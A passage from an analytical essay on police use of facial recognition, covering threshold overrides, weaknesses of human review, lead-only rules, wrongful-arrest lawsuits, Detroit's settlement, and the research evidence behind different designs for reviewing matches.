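Engineers use different terms, which are easy to misread. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) uses "misuse" for relying on a machine too much, which is close to automation bias and need not break any rule. It uses "abuse" for designers and managers automating a task without enough regard for the effect on the people who work with the machine. A detective who accepts a weak match because the software ranked it first is misusing the tool. An agency that gives its officers an app without any indication of confidence is arguably abusing automation,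 even if each officer follows instructions. The Harrelson search began as a violation, rather than misuse or abuse, and became misuse only when people trusted the result.

Repetition makes violations feel normal. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how NASA came to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 with seals that engineers knew were prone to damage. She writes that damaged seals came back from flight after flight without a disaster, so managers gradually came to see the damage as an acceptable risk. She called this the normalisation of deviance. A face-search unit gets even less warning than NASA did. It hears of a success if a search with an edited picture leads to an arrest, but it may hear nothing if the search points to an innocent person who is never charged.

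Incentives push the same way. A user gains from following a lead when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the lead is right, B is what a correct lead is worth to the user and C is what a wrong one costs the user. Suppose, with invented figures, that a correct lead saves a detective 20 hours of work and a wrong one wastes an hour. The detective gains by following any lead with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being right. Now suppose that each wrong lead also costs an innocent person the equivalent of 79 hours on average, counting the rare arrest. If that cost mattered as much to the detective as lost working time, the lead would need an 80% chance of being right.

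In 2025, the police inspectorate told British forces to "fully exploit" face recognition and to close no investigation before checking its images against the available databases, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. This is sensible advice for good pictures, but it also gives officers a reason to search with bad ones. The police, who benefit from leads, also set the limit. Jones told Parliament that a chief constable chooses the national threshold on the NPCC's behalf and that the Home Office issues no guidance on it.

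### Why the human check weakens as well

Police forces usually defend a risky search by saying that a reviewer will catch the mistakes. This assumes the reviewer is willing to answer "none of these". Someone who searches with a picture of a film star after a proper search has failed has already rejected that answer once. The people who override a limit are therefore often the least suited to check the results, and the override also gives them more mistakes to catch.

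The chance that a wrong person gets through is

P(software suggests a wrong person) × P(reviewer accepts that person)

An override can raise both factors. The next table uses invented figures for 100 suggested candidates. The neutral reviewer is as accurate as the earlier hypothetical reviewer was without advice, and the reviewer who wants a match has the same shift that advice produced in that earlier reviewer. In the last row, the picture is also blurred enough to halve the reviewer's sensitivity.

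| | Right people accepted | Wrong people accepted | Share of accepted who are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit respected, neutral reviewer | 72 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 3% |
| Limit overridden, neutral reviewer | 32 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 27% |
| Limit overridden, reviewer wants a match | 36 of 40 | 21 of 60 | 37% |
| The same, with a blurred picture | 32 of 40 | 31 of 60 | 49% |

An investigator who relies on the tool's tested accuracy and the reviewer's usual record expects the results in the first row. In the last row, nearly half the accepted matches are wrong. With the extra wrong candidates, even a neutral reviewer accepts 12 wrong matches instead of 2. The reviewer's eagerness then raises that number to 21, and the blur raises it to 31.

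The blur affects both the software and the reviewer. A second check adds most when it fails for different reasons from the first, but a face that is too small or dark for the software is often too small or dark for the reviewer. Editing the picture causes a different problem, because a reviewer who compares the candidate with the edited version is checking for a resemblance to made-up features. The reviewer can go back to the original, but that picture was too poor to search.

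The argument fits lowered thresholds less well. Edakoth and colleagues found that the extra strangers a lower threshold lets in are easier to reject. Reviewers may also stay more alert when many of the candidates are wrong. But the total number of errors still grows. In the British tests, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 made searches that returned a stranger about 12 times as common. Even if reviewers' error rate on those strangers fell from 21% to 8.5%, the rates for the hardest and easiest false matches in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment, they would accept about five times as many strangers. This estimate is rough because it combines two different experiments.

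It also matters whether the same person overrides the limit and checks the result. The agent in Oregon took the pictures, judged the match and acted on it. In Britain, a trained operator, who may have no stake in the case, reviews the candidates before the investigator sees them. This review protects people best if the operator knows where the probe image came from, because a clean, sharp picture gives no reason to suspect that part of the face belongs to someone else.

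### Weak leads and badly set limits

Defenders of these searches can fairly reply that a weak lead is better than none. Police follow anonymous tips that are usually wrong, and few people think police should ignore such tips in a murder case. If a sketch search has a 5% chance of including the killer among 200 candidates, and detectives can quietly rule people out with records they already hold, the search may be worth running.

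That defence works if the police treat the lead as weak. A tip comes with obvious reasons for doubt, such as a caller who won't give a name, but a candidate found from a sketch appears on the same screen as one found from a passport photograph, perhaps with a similar score. Ruling out 200 people takes time, so a detective may be tempted to start with the most likely face. Judging by the sketch test, even a detective who always recognised the right person on the list would succeed in only about one search in 20. If the detective chooses wrongly, a payment record could expose the mistake, but a witness shown the candidate's photograph might repeat it.

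Some limits are also wrong, so crossing them may do no harm. Essex Police said they would run live face recognition at a threshold of "0.6 or above" to treat different groups fairly. Campaigners pointed out in Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* that the figure came from tests of another company's algorithm. Scores from two algorithms are not comparable, so 0.6 could have been too low for the Essex system or higher than necessary. According to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, Essex had actually used a setting of 55 since August 2024, and later paused the system to work on its software and procedures. Police in London and South Wales use the algorithm from those tests at a threshold of 0.64. South Wales allows a lower setting only if the application gives a full rationale.

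The higher British threshold of 2024 may also have been badly set. The National Physical Laboratory notes that scores change with image quality, so police may need to adjust the threshold to the pictures they use. A setting that works for sharp portraits might reject nearly every correct match from a shop camera. In that case the chiefs were right to look for a different one. But the tests included intermediate settings, and a small trial that tracked what became of the extra candidates could have shown which was best. Instead, the chiefs went straight back to the old threshold and accepted its known bias without knowing how many more real leads it would produce.

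The evidence that both safeguards fail together is indirect, and it is the weakest part of the case against overrides. Experiments show that expectations sway people more when the evidence is ambiguous, as with inconclusive polygraph records and masked faces. Separate tests of algorithms show that poor pictures reduce accuracy. None of these studies tested reviewers who had chosen to override a limit and wanted a result. People might be more careful after crossing a limit, because they know the picture is bad. Mueller's participants did rely less on the system when its score was close to the threshold, but they could see the score and gained nothing from finding a match.

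A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could show reviewers the same faces with either the original probe image or an edited one, let half of the reviewers choose whether to search with the poor image, and reward some for finding a match and others for accuracy. If reviewers who chose to search and were rewarded for finding a match made no more false matches than the rest, the errors would come mainly from the images, and a neutral second reviewer would help little.

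## Do rules that call a match "only a lead" work?

Lead-only rules forbid an arrest based on a match alone. They are meant to keep false matches that reviewers miss from leading to wrongful arrests. The detectives who arrested Trevis Williams in Manhattan had a match report with a warning that the match was only a lead. They followed the rule literally, because they also had a witness's identification of him from a photo array.

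### What the rule leaves open

Whether the rule works depends on what counts as further evidence, which most versions do not define. An officer could count a witness's identification, an old conviction, or a personal opinion that the two pictures look alike. The opinion adds very little, since it is based on the same two pictures that the software compared.

British guidance has this gap. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) says that the investigating officer will "follow up all reasonable enquiries". In the shop theft example, the investigator makes an enquiry by looking up Adam's address, and finds that he lives two miles from the shop. The guidance leaves the investigator, who already believes that Adam is the thief, to decide whether it is reasonable to stop there.

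Many of these rules also apply only to the arrest. By then, the police may have shown the suspect's photograph to a witness, which can permanently alter the witness's memory. Telephoning the suspect does much less damage.

Requiring independent evidence could also be too strict for some uses. London's live alerts are nearly always correct, and an officer who approaches the wrong person can often discover the mistake by asking for identification. Requiring more evidence before that conversation would make the system nearly useless. The requirement makes more sense before an arrest, because the person may then spend days or months in jail before anyone checks again.

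The best argument against making an arrest on a match alone is that the officer rarely knows whether the match is a good one, and the score does not settle it. A very good match could arguably be enough, since American police need probable cause, which can be less than an even chance of guilt, and a match between two sharp portraits may well exceed that.

### What British inspectors found

The Home Office published tests that showed bias in the Police National Database algorithm. Its summary, *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, reported that police were "confident" that existing training and practice protected the public. The government also asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police in England and Wales, to check.

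HMICFRS published its findings on retrospective facial recognition (RFR), which police use for searches after a crime, on 11 November 2026, and they do not support that confidence. According to Bot Mutiny, the inspectors found that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". In police usage, intelligence guides an investigation, while evidence can go before a court. Some investigators did not always make enough enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the result and took inappropriate action.

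This is better evidence than a list of wrongful arrests, because the inspectors looked at ordinary practice as well as cases that ended in scandal. But "some investigators" and "a small number of cases" are not rates, and with so many searches, even a low rate could still mean many cases. CaraComp gives the inspectorate's count as 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and the 74% that returned a possible match come to about 215,600. If police acted wrongly after one in 1,000 of those, there would be over 200 cases a year.

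The number could also be far smaller, because operators reject most candidates before an investigator sees them. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches, or 2%. At that rate, the 291,341 searches would have produced about 5,900 leads, and one error in 1,000 leads would mean about six cases a year. The Scottish figure is a rough guide at best, because it includes searches of a database of child abuse images. The same review noted that Police Scotland had no specific policy on these searches.

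Narrowing the range requires good records, and the inspectors found that police did not always log their use of the software. Missing logs also make a lead-only rule hard to enforce, because a supervisor cannot check what an officer added to a match if the match is not in the file.

Reactions to the report were mixed. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch was alarmed that officers treated a result as evidence "rather than a probability score", in Bot Mutiny's paraphrase. That wording is also mistaken, since a similarity score is not a probability. Pete Fussey, who had observed London's live trials, pointed out that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny, but some investigators had accepted the computer's suggestion without further checks. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said the police were committed to responsible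 use and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities".

Better knowledge of the rule would help only if investigators then investigate well. Police Professional's *HMICFRS ‘extremely disappointed’ as forces fail to improve crime investigations* (2026) reports that the inspectorate had rated 13 forces on their investigations by September. It judged none good, four adequate, seven in need of improvement and two inadequate. These ratings cover all crime and do not show how detectives handle face matches in particular, but they mean that the rule depends for its decisive check on a part of policing that the inspectorate already considered weak.

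### What the data regulator's audits add

The ICO, the data protection regulator, has audited individual forces, with more varied results. In August 2025, the ICO (2025) reported a high level of assurance about the procedures in South Wales and Gwent, which are among the most experienced British users of the technology. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes later audits that found both good practice and room for improvement, including one in Leicestershire of searches made after a crime.

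The regulator published wider conclusions on 18 August 2026. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports mixed results across a sample of forces. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance was better for live face recognition than for searches after a crime. The areas that needed work included training, senior oversight, records of where images came from, and checks on accuracy and bias.

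The difference between the two uses is plausible. A dedicated team runs a live deployment on a set day, with considerable public attention, while search results go to investigators across a force. The lead-only rule matters most for searches, where the checks seem to be weaker.

But these audits provide little evidence about whether officers obey the rule. The ICO explained that they focus on governance and the handling of personal information. A force could keep excellent records and train everyone while its reviewers still accepted a fifth of the hardest false matches.

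### Three American lawsuits

In the United States, people whom police wrongly stop or arrest can sue, and courts must then decide how much checking the Constitution requires of police. The outcomes of these lawsuits vary more than the police mistakes that led to them.

One night in 2009, a plate reader on a San Francisco patrol car misread a digit on the number plate of Denise Green's Lexus and reported the car as stolen. The officers could not make out the plate in the reader's dark picture and asked a dispatcher, who confirmed that the number the reader had given belonged to a stolen vehicle. That vehicle was a grey truck. A sergeant who heard the report then stopped Green without reading her whole plate. Officers pointed guns at her and handcuffed her.

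The dispatcher only compared the machine's reading with a database, so this confirmation could not catch an error in the reading itself. Department policy required officers to verify a hit before a stop, but it did not specify which officer should do so when several were involved.

In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court overturned a ruling in favour of the police. It held that an unconfirmed hit could not by itself justify the stop, and that a jury should decide whether the sergeant had acted reasonably. Green's case was helped by how easy the missing check was, since anyone behind her car could have read the plate. Face matches are harder to check, because a glance can't settle whether two unfamiliar faces belong to the same person.

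Porcha Woodruff had less success in court. Detroit police arrested her for robbery and carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. A face search had led to an old mugshot of her, and the victim had then picked her from six photographs. Prosecutors dropped the charges. She sued the detective, but a federal judge dismissed her claim in August 2025.

The third case began on 30 August 2024, when a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller refused, and he left. *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026) gives the lawsuit's account of what followed. Detective Ryan Kilmer searched with a still from the bank's camera. The software returned an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man. Kilmer decided that Osorio was the culprit; the lawsuit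 does not explain why. It alleges that Osorio and the man at the bank looked very different and that Kilmer did nothing more to confirm the match.

Kilmer denies wrongdoing. He asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on the ground of qualified immunity, which protects American officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law. Judge S. Chad Meredith refused on 6 November 2026. ID Tech quotes his ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith added that there was good reason to think no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he reached his conclusion.

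### Why a photo array protects the officer

Woodruff's case differs most clearly from Osorio's in that the Detroit detective had the victim's identification as well as the match. On Osorio's account, the match was the only evidence. American courts normally accept a victim's identification as probable cause unless there is an obvious reason to doubt it.

A warrant also usually protects the officer who obtained it, unless the officer knowingly or recklessly misled the judge about something important. To decide whether an omission was important, a court adds the missing facts to the application and asks whether it would still have shown probable cause.

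Kilmer's alleged omission does badly on that test. If the software had pointed to two different men, at least one of the results was wrong, and a judge who knew this would have wanted to hear why the detective had chosen Osorio. The application in Woodruff's case looks stronger on the same test. Even if it had fully explained how the face search worked, it would still have included the victim's statement, "that's her".

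Relying on the victim's pick is reasonable only if the pick was independent of the search. A pick is much weaker evidence when face recognition supplied the suspect, but a court that applies the usual test will give it the same weight as any other pick.

The rulings therefore give police an incentive to show a suspect's photograph to a witness before making an arrest. An officer who arrests on a match alone may now have to face a jury, but one who shows the photograph first is probably safe, even though the reasons for suspecting that person may be hardly any better.

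Osorio won at a stage when the judge had to assume that the allegations were true, and Kilmer may still win the case. The ruling does not bind other courts, but Kentucky and Michigan are in the same federal appeals circuit, so the same appeals court could eventually decide what a match requires in both states.

Lawsuits are also a slow way to enforce a rule. The decision on whether Osorio could even continue his claim came more than two years after the incident at the bank.

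### Detroit's stricter rule

Detroit has the most specific answer to the photo array problem, because of another wrongful arrest. In October 2018, a man stole watches from a shop in the city. The state police ran a face search on a still from the shop's video, and it led to Robert Williams's driving licence photograph. Detroit police then showed six pictures to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked Williams. In January 2020, officers arrested him in front of his wife and daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

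The contractor's pick was barely independent of the software's match. She had no memory of the thief to compare with the pictures, so she was repeating the software's task with the same probe image. Kashmir Hill reported in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (The New York Times, 2020) that the search result came with a written warning that it was "an investigative lead only" and not probable cause.

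Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and a set of new rules. Detroit police may not arrest anyone based only on a face match, or on a match followed by a witness's pick from a photo array. They also may not show a witness a photo array because of a match unless they already have independent, reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime. The settlement also requires training on the technology's errors and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

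The order of the steps is the important part. Under an ordinary lead-only rule, police follow a weak match with a photo array, and the witness's pick then seems to provide the extra evidence the rule requires. In Detroit, the detective must look for other evidence, such as a payment record, before the witness sees a face that resembles the culprit's.

The stricter rule will also block some arrests of guilty people. Suppose police have 100 strong matches, 90 of them correct, and 100 weak ones, 20 of them correct. Suppose they also show each suspect to a witness, who picks a guilty suspect half the time and an innocent one 35% of the time.

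| | Guilty people picked | Innocent people picked |
|---|---|---|
| 100 strong matches | 45 | 3 or 4 |
| 100 weak matches | 10 | 28 |
| Total | 55 | about 31 |

An ordinary lead-only rule allows all of these arrests. Detroit's rule prevents nearly all the wrongful ones, since police will seldom find a payment record that links an innocent person to the crime. But independent evidence against the guilty can also be hard to find, because some assaults by strangers leave only a video and a frightened victim. If detectives can find it against eight in ten of the guilty, the rule prevents 11 of the 55 correct arrests. If they can find it against only two in ten, the rule prevents 44, and supporters of the technology would have a much stronger complaint.

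A department that could reliably tell strong matches from weak ones might do better with a rule for each. In these figures, allowing arrays only after strong matches would keep 45 of the correct arrests and cause three or four wrongful ones. Police would have to be strict about probe images, which they have often not been.

### Has it worked in Detroit?

Known wrongful arrests are too rare to show soon whether the rule works. Detroit had three between the start of 2019 and the settlement, those of Michael Oliver, Robert Williams and Woodruff. If the underlying rate had not changed, one would expect about 1.3 more by December 2026, with roughly a one in four chance of seeing none, even if every case became public immediately. Either a clean record since 2024 or a single new case would therefore be only weak evidence of whether the rule works.

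Researchers could learn more from the case files by checking, for every arrest that followed a match, whether the police had independent evidence before they showed the suspect to a witness. They could then compare arrests from before and after June 2024. The audit of old cases should supply the earlier data. Researchers could also measure the rule's downside by counting the matches that detectives dropped because they found no independent evidence.

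The comparison is harder because Detroit's police chief announced tighter rules on photo arrays in August 2023, after Woodruff sued, so any improvement may have started before the settlement. Publicity may also have made detectives more careful regardless of the rules.

### Rules written into law

Several American states have turned the lead-only rule into law, but the differences in their wording matter. Washington State prohibits police from using a match as the sole basis for probable cause, which does not solve the problem of the array. Maryland's 2024 law requires additional evidence that police obtained independently. A defence lawyer could argue that an array built on a search fails that test, but a prosecutor could reply that the witness is a separate person with their own memory. Indiana, like Detroit, prohibits arrests based only on a match and an array. In New Jersey, a legislative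 committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech.

The European Union's AI Act regulates the human check as well as the arrest. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be built so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, overrule them and "remain aware" of automation bias. For systems that identify people at a distance, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

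Awareness is a modest goal, since Fysh and Bindemann's students knew that some labels were wrong and were still misled by them. The requirement for two people is more concrete, but its value depends on whether the second person knows the first one's answer. A large exception covers police, border and asylum work where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate, so governments can remove it from the uses in which a false match can lead to jail.

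Under Article 26, when police run a search after a crime, they may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely" on the result. Like Washington's law, Article 26 does not specify what else is needed. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment delayed them to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

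Britain has no specific law on the subject. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, in *BSCC Response to Home Office Consultation*, argued that self-regulation and voluntary standards cannot be relied on to protect human rights. The government has accepted at least part of this argument. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out plans for a statute giving users of the technology specific powers and duties, and for an independent body that can enforce standards.

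Under the plan of 4 November 2026, the new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using a tool. The government would also write a legal code of practice and require independent tests for bias. But the Home Office announcement does not propose a rule on what evidence police need in addition to a match before they arrest someone. Its most specific limit is that officers using live cameras should believe wanted people could be in the area. The code might include a rule on evidence, since it is not yet written and the government intends to write it with the watchdog, which does not yet exist.

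| Rule | Are a match and a photo array enough for an arrest? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Typical lead-only policy | Usually | The department itself |
| Washington State | The law does not exclude it | Courts |
| Maryland | Arguable | Courts |
| Detroit | No | A federal court, until 2028 |
| EU AI Act | The Act does not say | National authorities, from December 2027 |
| UK plan | Not yet decided | A future watchdog, through the courts |

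### Can a safeguard make things worse?

Ben Green, a technology policy scholar unrelated to the San Francisco case, thinks rules about human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. Some prohibit decisions made solely by an algorithm, some require that a person be free to overrule it, and some require meaningful human involvement.

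He argues first that these policies assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. The experiments he reviews show that people are bad at this, and that training and explanations do not reliably fix it. He also argues that the policies make a tool harder to object to without making it safer. They give officials a reason to adopt tools they might otherwise have rejected, because a person will supposedly catch the errors. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

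Recent events in Britain fit this account well. Human review was the main justification for the lower, more biased threshold. When the Home Office announced its plan, it quoted Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who said that with "a real police officer making the final decision" and other safeguards, he had no doubt that live face recognition would make people safer. A week later, the inspectors reported that some officers had not known what a search result meant. Basu and the inspectors were discussing different uses of the technology, but both uses were defended by pointing to human review.

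In the Kentucky case, Florence's police had a lead-only policy, and Osorio's lawyers use it to show that the detective broke the department's own rules. The department can also use the policy to shift blame to the detective, by saying it told him not to rely on the software it gave him.

However, Green's evidence is mainly about asking people to use their judgment on an algorithm's output, and a rule like Detroit's does not have to depend on that judgment. A supervisor can see that a file contains no payment record, phone record or fingerprint without being good at comparing faces. The rule can work even if every reviewer defers to the software, provided somebody reads the file and can refuse the warrant. Osorio's lawyers could also use the Florence policy because it was specific, whereas an instruction to "exercise care" would have given them much less to work with.

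Someone still has to decide what counts as independent evidence, and a detective who is sure of a suspect will accept weak support. The detective might count a car registered in the right city as corroboration. The rule may also become a formality, with officers looking for one acceptable item and then ignoring evidence that points the other way. A court can enforce Detroit's settlement, so these problems could at least come to light there, but only the department's own managers enforce most lead-only rules.

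Green's proposal goes further than enforcement. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the tool suits the task and that the planned human oversight works in practice, and the public could then review and reject its case. Applying this to the British plan would mean testing the operators and investigators as well as the algorithm. Researchers could show working police operators the pictures of strangers that the software returned in the laboratory tests and count how many they accept as matches.

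## Which designs for human review have evidence behind them?

Ben Green proposes requiring agencies to prove that their human oversight works. To do so, an agency would first need a procedure worth testing. Psychologists and forensic scientists have suggested several, and some have experimental support. Most of that evidence comes from students, volunteers, and fingerprint or firearms examiners, and little of it comes from police officers comparing faces.

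### Hiding scores, records and ranks

The simplest remedy is to show reviewers less information. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that search systems could leave out biographical details, hide the similarity scores and shuffle the candidate list. The reviewer would see only the probe image and the candidates' faces, so neither a criminal record nor the software's ranking could influence the comparison.

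The case is strongest for hiding biographies from reviewers. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, about half of all identifications were of the candidate randomly assigned a record of similar crimes. The investigator can always look up the real record later. Telling reviewers to ignore the biography would probably not be enough. *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2024) cites a meta-analysis covering 8,474 people, in which inadmissible evidence influenced jurors' verdicts despite instructions to ignore it.

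It is harder to judge whether reviewers should see the system's score. Mueller and colleagues found that people who saw a score leaned less towards answering "same" than people who saw only a verdict. In a further experiment, 111 people who judged the same pairs without the system's help also leaned more towards "same" than those who saw scores. A clear score from an accurate system may therefore make reviewers more careful than no score. But that system was right about every pair, which police cannot expect with blurred stills. The worst option seems to be showing only the word "match", because it tells reviewers the software's answer without showing how close the decision was.

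Shuffling the list is meant to counter the tendency of fingerprint examiners to make their false identifications near the top. Some reviewers will still favour whichever face comes first, but that face will no longer usually be the closest lookalike. Shuffling does not make the comparison easier, and the Australian passport staff who misjudged about half of their lists were working from shuffled ones. It also slows reviewers down, because they have to search for the right person, who is nearly always ranked first before shuffling when the photographs are good.

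Stewart and Kukucka's compromise is to hide the scores until the reviewer has recorded a decision, then reveal them and document any change. Participants in Hua and colleagues' time-pressure experiment worked in this order. Without the recorded first answers, the researchers could not have counted how often people switched from a right answer to a wrong one. A delayed reveal lets a supervisor or a court see that a reviewer gave in to the software, though it doesn't prevent the reviewer from doing so.

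### Looking at the probe first

Linear sequential unmasking controls the order in which an examiner sees all the information. The examiner studies the trace from the crime scene and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print or face. According to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, the method also restricts which of those notes the examiner may change afterwards and requires the examiner to document every change.

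An expanded version applies the same idea to all the information in a case. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A handwriting expert, for example, would study the disputed letter before seeing any of the suspect's handwriting.

Linear sequential unmasking is meant to prevent errors like the one in the Mayfield case. After seeing Mayfield's print, the FBI examiner changed his reading of features he had already marked in the Madrid print, and each change made the Madrid print look more like Mayfield's. Under linear sequential unmasking, he would have had to justify those changes or leave the features alone. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI laboratory later emphasized a linear approach partly in response to this error.

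In the shop theft example, the reviewer would describe the thief's ear before seeing Adam's. The reviewer could still blame the difference between them on the camera angle, but would have to write that down. Noting that the thief's ear is too blurred to describe would be just as useful, because the reviewer could not later count it as a point of agreement.

There is little direct evidence that sequencing reduces errors. Oberlader and Verschuere gave 308 people without professional expertise a case description and asked them to rate an offender's risk on a standard scale. Irrelevant information biased the ratings, and putting the case information in order of relevance did not prevent this. The experiment did not use images, so it does not rule out using the method for faces. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, a reply to critics, the researchers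 described the experiment as an initial test of one core part of the method, which they still consider promising.

One plausible reason for the failure is that sequencing only delays irrelevant information, so a reviewer who learns about a conviction last still knows about it when making the final judgment. For face review, it would be safer to withhold the conviction and use sequencing for things the reviewer has to see, such as the candidate's face. Even then, sequencing cannot correct for real resemblance. Ten points in the Madrid print did match Mayfield's finger, and an examiner who had recorded them before seeing his print would still have found that they matched.

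### Separate answers, combined afterwards

In most police searches, a person approves or rejects the software's answer. Alternatively, the person can judge the faces without knowing that answer. Howard and colleagues suggest that a third party then combine the person's judgment with the software's.

Phillips and colleagues tested this by converting the software's similarity scores to the rating scale people had used, then averaging the human and software ratings for each pair of faces. They did this for two existing tests, whose participants ranged from students to forensic examiners. The table shows average accuracy as AUC, where 1 is perfect.

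| | 84 pairs, 73 people | 20 pairs, 184 people |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Software combined with each person | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Software combined only with people of similar accuracy | 0.969 | 0.975 |

Combining the software's answers with every person's helped on average in the first test and hurt in the second. Even in the first, about a quarter of the combinations did worse than the software alone. The outcome depended mostly on the gap in accuracy between the person and the software. People usually improved the software's answers if they were at most 0.092 less accurate than it in the first test, or 0.188 in the second. The last row shows the results of using the software's answer alone for anyone beyond those limits.

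This works better than showing people the machine's answer and letting them make the final decision, which has usually produced worse results than the machine alone. But Phillips and colleagues measured the benefit on the same data they used to choose the best limits, so a new group of reviewers would probably gain less. The algorithms also date from 2015 and 2017. Fewer people come close to today's best software, at least on good photographs, so fewer would qualify for inclusion.

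Averaging is also less suited to police searches than to laboratory tests. Every face on a candidate list is there because the software scored it highly, so including the score again adds little new information. A very high score could also outweigh the judgement of a reviewer who had noticed that the ears were different. Police could instead keep the reviewer's judgement separate from the software's score and pursue a candidate only if both favour a match. The reviewer could then still rule out a candidate, and the investigator would have a second opinion that did not come from the software.

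### A second reviewer who does not know the first answer

Many forensic laboratories have a second examiner check each match. The value of this check depends on a conditional probability:

P(both accept a false match) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first did)

Suppose, with invented figures, that two reviewers each accept 20 of every 100 false matches. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer will accept 20% of the 20 that the first accepted, which leaves four. If the second reviewer repeats the first one's verdicts, all 20 remain.

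Keeping the first reviewer's verdict from the second does not guarantee the lower figure. Suppose that 25 of the 100 false matches are very close lookalikes, and that each reviewer accepts 65% of those and 5% of the other 75. Each reviewer still accepts 20 of the 100, but the two are now likely to be wrong about the same pairs.

| How the second reviewer works | False matches that both accept, out of 100 |
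|---|---|
| Separately, with independent errors | 4 |
| Separately, but the same 25 pairs are hard for both | about 11 |
| Knows the first verdict and repeats it | 20 |

Real examiners seem to fall between these extremes. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* reports that examiners wrongly excluded 8.8% of matching prints. An independent second examiner would have repeated an estimated 19% of those errors, about twice the share expected if examiners' errors were unrelated, but would still have caught about four in five. When the original examiners saw the same prints again months later, they repeated about 30% of their errors, so a colleague is a better check than a second look by the same examiner. These errors were all missed matches, and false matches may follow a different pattern.

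*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a European study of firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. For instance, if informed examiners disagreed in 2% of cases, uninformed ones would disagree in about 9%. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status. The true answer in casework is rarely certain, so some of the extra disagreements may have been mistakes by the second examiner, but a second examiner who hardly ever disagrees cannot catch many errors.

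A blind second check would add fairly little work for police. If reviewers in England and Wales accepted matches at the Scottish rate, there would be about 5,900 a year to check. But if second reviewers received only accepted matches, they would know the first reviewer had accepted every pair. To keep the check blind, a force would have to mix in pairs that the first reviewer had rejected. With equal numbers of each, the second reviewers would make about 12,000 comparisons a year.

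Requiring two people to agree also loses real matches. Edakoth and colleagues tested untrained volunteers, who recognised 67% of the software's least certain true matches. Two such people working independently would both recognise only about 45% of them. A force could send disagreements to a specialist examiner, whose careful methods are too slow and expensive to use for every search.

A small force with only one trained reviewer can still gain accuracy by averaging that person's repeated judgments of the same pair. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, 113 people took the same 80-pair test three times in one session, and averaging each person's own answers improved accuracy. Averaging the answers of different people helped more. A second experiment spread the tests over three weeks, but the wait between tests added no further benefit.

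### Choosing reviewers and measuring them at work

Training courses have done little for accuracy, so some agencies choose staff for their natural ability. To measure how much this helps, Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues gave 114 students a set of face tests and a week later had them review candidate lists of four passport photographs (*Improving face identification with specialist teams*, 2018). The average student judged 70.5% of the lists correctly, while students who had scored well above average on the first tests judged 77.9% correctly.

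The selected students found slightly more of the right people (78.1% against 74.5%) and raised far fewer false alarms (13.1% against 20.8%). Balsdon and colleagues call the average gain surprisingly modest, but a cut of more than a third in false alarms is substantial for preventing wrongful arrests.

Averaging the answers of three unselected students improved accuracy more than selection did, raising AUC from 0.873 to 0.941. Averaging the answers of three selected students raised it to 0.963. These gains required the students to answer separately, so three officers discussing a face might not achieve them.

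A police force choosing reviewers would do better to test applicants on stills from shop cameras than to rely on a standard face test. The best predictor of how well students reviewed candidate lists was their performance on a similar task with different faces a week earlier, and standard face tests predicted it less well. Curley and colleagues found no relation between scores on a well-known test of face memory and accuracy in their own experiment, and they warn against selecting people on a single test. People selected for being good with faces may still be swayed by suggestion as easily as anyone else.

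Tests at recruitment are weak evidence of how a reviewer will perform two years later under a heavy workload. One way to measure that is to plant known false matches among the real cases. Airports similarly insert pictures of fake weapons into baggage X-rays. The fingerprint experiment that mixed altered lists into examiners' normal work shows that this is practical in forensic casework too.

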